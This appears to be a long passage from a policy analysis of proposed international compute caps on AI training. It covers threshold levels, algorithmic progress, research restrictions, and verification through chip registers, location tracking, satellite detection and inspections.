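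Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, at least some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used more than 10^25.

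The table compares these and other models with the proposed per-run caps. The last row is a guess by Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, about a large model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 times over | Within | Within |
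| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times over | Within | Within |
| A 2026 Claude model in the range that McCandlish's remark suggests | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 to 100 times over | Up to 10 times over | Within, at a tenth of the cap or less |
| Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's speculative estimate | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 times over | 15 times over | Within |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times over | 50 times over | Within, at half the cap |
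| Anthropic's next large model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1,500 times over | 150 times over | 1.5 times over |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped every model in the table, while a cap of 10^27 would have stopped no released model. Aguirre's broader way of counting hardly changes this. Suppose a Claude model took 10^26 FLOP and learned partly from the outputs of a larger one that took 3 × 10^26. The total would be 4 × 10^26, less than half of the higher cap. The one conflicting figure comes from Sacks, who, according to EconoTimes, associates the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP. That would put them at the limit already, but Anthropic's disclosure makes the figure doubtful for most of the Claude models.

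The cap would let a developer as efficient as Anthropic train a model with at least ten times the compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Aguirre might reply that the cap is supposed to prevent superintelligence and that none of these models is superintelligent. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). Most of the following year's models were still below 10^26, so the frontier advanced without getting much closer to the cap.

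Total compute is also a weak guide to capability across companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and wants regulators to consider a model's actual abilities and the speed of AI research as well as the size of a training run. A single FLOP level will therefore be stricter for an inefficient developer than for an efficient one.

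backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because dangerous models may need less hardware than the planners assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10^26. If those guesses are right, the disclosure is much worse news for the highest caps than for the lowest, because a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow ten times the compute such a model needs, while the model would still exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of a hundred.

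OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training (lower is better). Each company would commit not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. A developer with better pre-training methods would reach the limit with less compute, so a loss limit would restrict efficient and inefficient companies more equally than a compute cap would.

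Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code or solve science problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and then use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable. A cap on total training FLOP at least counts the compute used in that stage.

### Setting a cap too high or too low

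If a cap is too high, someone may legally build a system that nobody can control. If it is too low, people lose useful models for no gain in safety. (Miotti describes these errors the wrong way round, writing that a threshold set "too low" could let companies develop human-level AI, but the rest of the argument makes the meaning clear.)

A regulatory threshold can also be too high, although the consequences are milder than with a hard cap. McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulators' reach. A regulator who discovers such a gap can add duties afterwards, but by the time a hard cap is found to be too high, a dangerous model might already exist.

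A government could approach the choice one power of ten at a time. Suppose it is considering whether to raise a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Let p be the probability that the extra room allows a disaster, H the harm that the disaster would do, and B the benefit of the additional models. Raising the cap is worthwhile only if

B > p × H.

If the disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the models would do good, the government should raise the cap only if p is below 0.1%. If the harm is ten times the benefit, it can accept a p of up to 10%.

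Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. If, for illustration, that risk is spread evenly over the five powers of ten above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in the cap carries a 2% risk. An increase then makes sense only if the harm of extinction is less than 50 times the benefit. Almost nobody would value slightly better software at a fiftieth of human survival, so on these assumptions the cap should not be raised. This is roughly why Scher and colleagues choose a conservative level despite their uncertainty.

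The weak point is the value of p, because spreading the risk evenly is arbitrary. Someone who thinks current methods are nowhere near producing an uncontrollable system would put p close to zero for the next few steps, and would see a cap of 10^24 as a large sacrifice that prevents nothing. Years of using existing models without disaster are a reason to lower p for the scales and methods that people have already tried. This is the best argument for anchoring a cap to a known model, and it is why the evidence about 10^24 is much better than the evidence about 10^27.

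The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them. It can raise a cap that proves too strict, although Aguirre admits that the delay matters because cures for diseases would take longer to arrive. But once a company has built a powerful system at great expense, it is under pressure to use it, others are tempted to steal it, and withdrawing it after it has spread is extremely difficult. Someone who is very unsure about p therefore has a reason to start low and raise the cap later.

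However, a strict cap protects nobody if countries refuse to adopt it. Suppose a cap of 10^24 would remove 80% of the risk and has a 10% chance of adoption, while a cap of 10^27 would remove 10% and has a 50% chance. On average, the strict cap removes 8% of the risk and the loose one 5%, so the strict cap is the better proposal. If the strict cap had only a 5% chance of adoption, it would remove 4% of the risk on average, and the loose cap would be better.

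## Revising a cap as training methods improve

Even a well-chosen cap gets looser over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. To keep the best legal model from becoming more capable, a regulator would have to set

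cap after t years = starting cap / g^t.

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6, so the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20. If the cap stayed at 10^24, a developer in the fifth year could build a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start if g is 3, or 7.8 × 10^27 if g is 6.

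The table starts from a cap of 10^24 FLOP and adds a much faster rate that one researcher considers likely. The last column is for 16 H100s at full use, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 3 years | Cap after 5 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the five-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |
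| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.3 hours |
| Twentyfold | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 20 seconds |

At the start, those 16 chips need two years to reach the cap. To preserve that delay, governments would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. The limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or after a year and a half at the sixfold rate. Soon afterwards, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

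### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to give each of 179 models a single capability score. They then related the score C to the training compute F, in FLOP:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since those in the same family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

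Based on the same figures, scores would still rise by about 0.3 a year if a fixed cap kept compute from increasing. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and its GPT-5 scored 2.65, so better methods alone would produce a gain of that size in about three and a half years.

The main uncertainty is in k, because the three families give quite different values for it. The resulting estimates of g range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly fall is severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

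*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher estimate. It covers "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has falls. This kind of progress matters most for holding a cap's effect constant. Despite the title, the median estimate is 16-fold a year, and the author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One commenter on the LessWrong version thinks even the lower figures are too high.

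A single yearly rate may also be the wrong model. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from switching from an older network design to the transformer and from better balancing model size with training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so progress might weaken a low cap more slowly than a high one. If growing training runs produced much of the measured progress, a cap that stopped their growth would also slow progress. This is the best reason to think the table is too pessimistic, but it relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments. Ho and colleagues agree that the rate might depend on scale, but they had too little data to test this.

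A regulator may not need to hold capability constant, either. If a dangerous model would take M times as much compute as the cap allows today, the cap remains safe for

ln M / ln g years.

A hundredfold margin would last about four years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, about two and a half years if they became six times as efficient, and about a year and a half if they became twenty times as efficient. Nobody knows how large the margin actually is.

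### Who can change the number

The proposals leave later levels of the cap to future decisions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti's 2023 draft, would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The draft has no voting rule for these meetings, so the cap would presumably stay the same if the states disagreed. The states would also negotiate to create an agency with the power to adjust the cap. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

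Lowering the cap would be unusually disruptive under this treaty because the treaty bans possession as well as training. If the cap fell from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, anyone using a model trained with an amount of compute between those levels would have to give it up. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a lower cap would restrict new training but leave existing models in use.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene a panel of experts and give regulators the power to act quickly on new evidence. This follows the example of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without approval from the full Parliament. To set the new cap, the panel would test models on a broad range of tasks, and lower the cap when a model matched an earlier score with less compute. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, for example, the cap might fall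 by a factor of five. They do not specify which tests to use, and want a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

Such a panel might struggle to tell a real acceleration from noise. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, and their method detected it within two or three months under moderate noise. But in simulations with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The panel would often cut the cap needlessly if it responded to every alarm, but might act too late if it waited for more evidence.

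In Aguirre's plan, an international agency and the member states would agree on limits, which the states would then make law. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if this seemed safe, for instance because developers could offer provable safety guarantees. Raising the cap would therefore require much stronger evidence than lowering it, which makes sense if setting the cap too high is more dangerous than setting it too low.

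Scher and colleagues propose the fastest procedure. If waiting would create a security risk, the director of the treaty's technical agency can immediately change the FLOP levels, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change. A government whose companies benefited from a looser cap could therefore restore that cap by blocking the tighter one.

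To inform these decisions, the agency may test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute can now produce. The treaty also has a general review conference every three years. Over three years, an unchanged cap would become 27 times too high at the threefold rate and 216 times too high at the sixfold rate, so the treaty depends on the agency and the two governments to act between conferences.

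None of these plans lowers the cap automatically. A treaty could instead cut the cap to a third of its level each year unless members agreed to stop, so a deadlock would make the rule stricter rather than looser. But nobody knows the right rate. If the schedule assumed sixfold annual progress and the true figure was threefold, the cap would be 32 times stricter than intended after five years.

### Whether scarce compute would slow the improvements

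A cap might slow algorithmic progress if researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods. Barnett's 2025 study of 36 innovations suggests that they often don't, since even very strict caps would have ruled out only about half of those innovations.

Many of the experiments behind these innovations could run on one chip. A single H100 at half speed could repeat all the published transformer experiments in less than a day, and those for RMSNorm, a method that helps keep training stable, in about three days. Doubling a cap would make little difference to the share of innovations it rules out, because the compute needed for them ranges over several powers of ten.

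The compute used for such experiments has grown much faster than the computing performance available per dollar, which rose about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. This could mean good ideas are getting harder to test, or that researchers had more compute and used it. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. It also leaves out the earlier work each innovation built on.

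Even if the median innovation takes 10^24 FLOP by 2028, as the trend suggests, a per-run cap at that level might not slow progress, because Barnett's figures are totals across many training runs. A researcher could spend 10^24 FLOP on a thousand small experiments without any of them coming near the cap. Only a limit on a researcher's total compute would prevent that.

### Restricting research as well

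If scarce compute doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods, governments might have to restrict the research itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that they would probably need to do so to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at a rate of threefold a year. A regulator might have no warning of the next such method. A different approach to AI might even need so little compute that no FLOP cap could stop it. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

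The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods for scattered clusters, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing any work that the technical agency prohibits outright. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

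This kind of secrecy has precedents. Under a US law from 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

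American and Chinese officials could enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. It would be hard to recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

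Restricting research would have considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it "controversial and normally a bad idea". A better training method for medical images might also improve general-purpose models, so officials would have to make difficult judgements about harmless work. A ban on more efficient chips would sacrifice the electricity they could save. Governments could misuse the power to track researchers, and some researchers would move to countries outside the agreement. States might refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes.

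AI systems that can do AI research would make these restrictions much less effective, since interviews and employment records cover only people. Barnett warns that companies are racing to build such systems.

An imperfect ban could still make a cap last much longer. If it reduced yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap with a hundredfold safety margin would last 11 years instead of four. People who want a cap to last decades therefore have a strong reason to accept some restrictions on research, while those who want only a few years to prepare might reasonably decide that the restrictions aren't worthwhile.

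### Gains from inference and post-training

A model can also become more capable after its main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that letting a model use more compute for each answer can improve its outputs. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps.

A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first reasons for a million tokens, the same answer takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much. A cap on training does not cover this compute. Aguirre's cap covers all the compute behind an output, but at 10^27 FLOP it would rarely restrict a model of this size.

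Better prompts can improve a finished model without further training. Lowering the training cap wouldn't undo these gains, because the model already exists. A ban on possessing the model could in principle cover it, but governments would have to find the copies.

Barnett sees one reason for optimism. If a model needs a very large amount of reasoning to reach a dangerous level of ability, perhaps only big clusters can provide it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But a model that is dangerous in ordinary use might run on only a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 or more. Governments would then have to monitor very small clusters.

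Post-training causes a similar problem. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. If post-training methods improved threefold each year, that limit would have to fall to 4 × 10^20 FLOP after five years to have the same effect. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about seven hours.

These gains can come quickly. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models. Barnett notes in a 2025 study that post-training has generally used much less compute than pre-training. Experiments to improve post-training may therefore need less compute as well. If so, a cap would do even less to slow them.

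### Limiting capabilities directly

If governments limited capabilities instead of compute, they wouldn't have to keep recalculating a compute cap. A law prohibiting AI that could automate AI research, for example, would apply whether the developer used 10^24 FLOP or 10^21, and whether the capability came from training or longer reasoning. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms might make compute largely irrelevant and force governments to regulate by capability or risk. Miotti's treaty already allows states to add national rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

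It is hard to tell before training whether a model will break the limit. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a developer knows the planned compute F but can only estimate b for a new method. Even if the developer predicts the overall score accurately, the model could be better or worse at a particular skill than that score suggests. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and several did worse on one that involved images.

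Testing the finished model gives better evidence, but may come too late. Developers run many copies of a model during training and save intermediate versions. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A developer who deleted a dangerous model would have no reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if it approached the limit. This would work best for abilities that emerge gradually and that inspectors know how to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because the tests can miss unknown dangers. Barnett adds that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. A better prompt might also reveal an ability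 after the model had passed its tests.

For now, it makes more sense to use compute to decide which training runs may start under the cap, and test results to decide when to lower it. Even then, the first model whose test results show that the cap is too high might be dangerous. To reduce that risk, regulators would have to lower the cap while the models they test still seem safe.

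## Checking that a cap is kept

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, to check that a cap is kept, inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break it. They divide the work into three tasks: keeping declared facilities within the rules, tracking new chips until they reach a declared facility, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

A comparison of eight proposals found that all of them include measures for declared facilities and new chips. But Aguirre's plan and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues include nothing for finding undeclared chips. *A Narrow Path* proposes searching for them with satellites, aircraft and electricity data. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Without any such measures, inspectors see only the chips a country declares.

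### Keeping declared facilities within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already check compliance reliably. The inspectors would have continuous access to the chips, helped by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This would work, but governments would have to agree to leave hardware worth billions of dollars idle whenever inspectors were unsure. Better ways of recognising prohibited work would therefore make a treaty much easier to accept.

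Software can already separate AI training from other work fairly well. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. If that rate held in a data centre running 1,000 jobs a day, the software would misjudge about 50 of them. Nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who try to mislead it.

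Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. The developer would regularly save the model's parameters and record the data used in between. An inspector would then pick a stretch of the run, redo it from one saved version, and check that the result matches the next saved version. To keep the model secret, the two sides could do this on a cluster they both trust. Ansari judges that this method still needs research, since nobody has developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

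Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a prohibited run uses a fraction f of the chips in a facility, and inspectors check the logs of n chips chosen at random, the chance of missing the run is

(1 − f)^n.

In a facility with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 260 chips at half speed, or 0.26% of the total. Inspectors must check about 1,150 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it. For a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period, they need to check only about 115. A lower cap therefore requires much more inspection, even in known facilities. These figures hold only if each chip keeps a trustworthy log, which current chips don't.

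### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at the factories that make the memory and processors and continues until the finished chips are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the treaty. This limit is the closest the draft comes to a cap on total compute, though the draft gives no figure for it.

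Koopmanschap and Barten consider such monitoring sufficient for now, but they look only at technical obstacles, and the political ones may be harder to overcome. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its participation in a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows these inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). China is also building its own chip supply chain, which foreign inspectors would need to enter.

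### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's main result is that researchers using public information can mostly find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Satellite images reveal data centres largely through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and draws about as much electricity as many ordinary businesses.

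The 10-megawatt figure comes from one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier on known data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show how small a data centre can be and still be detected, and intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites of 1,000. All these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

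This limit matters much less for a high cap than for a low one. A site with 10,000 H100s at full use would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so satellites would probably reveal most sites large enough to break a cap at that level in a reasonable time. But 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so governments that chose that cap would have to rely mainly on other evidence.

Sales records are the most promising alternative, because sellers know where they sent their chips even when the buyers are small. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. But smuggling leaves gaps in these records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

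### The register and the inspections

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to send the technical agency a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The country must update it at least every 90 days.

A country that wants to move AI chips must give at least 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips stay under the same rules until the agency certifies their destruction, since somebody might repair them.

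Under a slower timetable in an appendix to the draft, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest clusters could take two years. This is more realistic than finding everything in 120 days, and it would secure most of the world's chips almost immediately because a few large facilities hold them. The delay still matters under a low cap, because a cluster of just under 100 H100s that stayed unregistered for two years could complete six runs of 10^24 FLOP.

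If a country suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages by forbidding countries to interfere with each other's satellites. This veto is a serious weakness because the treaty depends on the two countries being able to check each other.

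### What each type of cap requires

Inspectors need different evidence for each type of cap, and an owner has to give up different secrets.

| Type of cap | What inspectors must know | Main evidence | What the owner must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run | What the chips computed | Training code, chip logs, repeated calculations | Methods and data |
| Per-facility | How many chips are at each site | Satellite images, site visits, the chip register | Locations and chip counts |
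| Per-entity | Who owns or rents the chips | Sales records, company accounts, cloud contracts | Purchases and customers |

A per-facility cap is probably the easiest to check, because an inspector can count chips without learning what they compute. *A Narrow Path* proposes a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If that cap applies to sites, satellites have a good chance of finding any site large enough to break it. The plan's licensing level of 10^17 FLOP/s is much harder to enforce, because it is only about 100 H100-equivalents, which fit in a shipping container.

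Public information would already help a great deal in checking a per-entity cap. Epoch AI identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 78%. It relied mainly on analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. Its separate survey of large data centres matched only about 15% of the chips to a site, so outsiders know much more about who owns chips than about where they are.

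The largest owners are the easiest to trace, and five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner include 1.12 million that belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million in a mixed group of smaller and unknown owners. Suppose each company were capped at 10% of the world's compute, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. A company in the mixed group could exceed that cap only by owning 60% of the group's compute, which is very unlikely. But with a cap of 250,000, the group could contain 13 companies at the limit, so a regulator who chose that level would need legal power to demand sales records.

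Epoch AI's figures are less useful for checking a cap on countries, because they leave out smuggled chips and don't show which country the chips are in. They also show only who owns the chips, so checking a cap on the compute companies use would also require rental records.

Chip sellers are starting to collect such records. Nvidia now asks "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, for a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies also requires data centres to know who their customers are. A regulator would still have to combine the records from different cloud companies.

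### Checks built into chips

Location reporting was the only on-chip check approaching wide use by late 2026. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, software on the chip answers, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

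*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about the cost, which it calls "non-trivial". CSET considers these timed messages, backed up by physical inspections, the best way to verify location. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

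In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association objected to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks, calling the checks "potentially infeasible". But a congressman said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

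On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was already monitoring more than 100,000 chips. That is probably less than 1% of the world's AI compute, but it makes it hard to defend the claim that checking the location of chips is infeasible.

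Location reports would help with only some caps. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The reports also don't show who is renting the chip or what it is computing.

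A per-run cap would benefit most from a secure meter that counted each chip's operations, but no working prototype exists. H100s can already prove which firmware they are running. Large training runs need many chips working together, however, and Ansari found that as of April 2026 the H100's protected mode did not work across several chips at once. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A treaty adopted sooner would have to rely on human inspectors.

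### Privacy, secrecy and sovereignty

Some policy experts say that even location tracking would raise major privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia argues that any secret way into a chip is a weakness that needs fixing. Software experts reply that a chip can report its location without becoming less secure, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. That is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't cover inspecting a training run, which means reading a company's code and data.

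Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in its nuclear inspections, and that American regulators place two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. The comparison is imperfect, because an inspector who counts fuel rods learns little that a competitor could use, while one who checks how a company uses its AI chips might learn more.

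The draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But the agency passes everything it receives to the United States and China, so a French company that declared a training run would be sharing its methods with both governments. Countries outside the Executive Council have good reason to object to this. A treaty could address much of their objection by sending the two governments only the inspectors' conclusions, but both governments would then have to trust the agency, and the draft assumes they won't.

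Military and intelligence data centres are harder to check. At sensitive sites like these, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Few governments would sign without such an exception, but it weakens verification in the places where a government could most easily run a secret project. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, who Scher and colleagues hope would expose such projects.

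Remote off-switches raise the strongest sovereignty objection, because whoever controls them could shut down another country's AI industry. China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access. A treaty could require several governments to agree before anyone disabled a chip, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Registers, inspections and location checks don't need an off-switch, so governments could begin with those.

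## Whether the caps target concentration or absolute danger

A compute cap may be meant to prevent anyone from building an AI system that humans can't control, which would be dangerous whoever built it. It may also be meant to prevent one company or country from becoming far more powerful than everyone else, which would be dangerous even if its AI did what its owners wanted. Many people who propose caps worry about both dangers, but a rule that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

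### What the proposals are for

The treaty drafts are mainly about losing control of AI. In the preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti warns of a catastrophe for all humankind, caused by either uncontrolled AI or people misusing it. Miotti also wants to end races between countries and between corporations, because they make a catastrophe more likely. None of these concerns is an objection to a single dominant company, which would have no rival to race. The draft does ask states to spread AI's benefits around the world, but only through good-faith cooperation. Miotti (2026) gives the same reason for acting in the more recent *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

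Scher and colleagues include concentrated power among the risks of AI, since a government could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and policing. But they think humanity would probably survive this, whereas an AI that permanently disempowered people would plausibly cause their extinction. Their main reason for a halt is therefore misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They add that people who don't share this worry might support a halt for other reasons.

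Aguirre gives concentration more weight and puts it first in the essay's list of threats, because a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy into AI systems they run. But Aguirre justifies the compute caps as a way to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on other measures to deal with concentration below the caps.

A limit on shares of compute can either break up a concentration or preserve one. The balance of power guarantees that Aarne and Petrie describe are meant to keep any state from getting too far ahead of the others. The US Diffusion rule also dealt with relative position, but it was meant to protect America's lead, along with its security. It required American companies with the broadest export approval to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

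| Proposal | What it caps | Main purpose | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Compute used to develop one AI system | Prevent a catastrophe from uncontrolled or misused AI | Absolute |
| *A Narrow Path* | A training run, and possibly a cluster | Prevent human extinction | Absolute |
| Aguirre | Compute behind an output, and the speed of a running system | Prevent runaway superintelligence | Absolute, with concentration as a further concern |
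| Scher and colleagues | A training run | Postpone superintelligence until it is safe | Absolute, with concentration as a further concern |
| Aarne and Petrie | A state's training inputs or total compute | Keep states roughly balanced | Relative |
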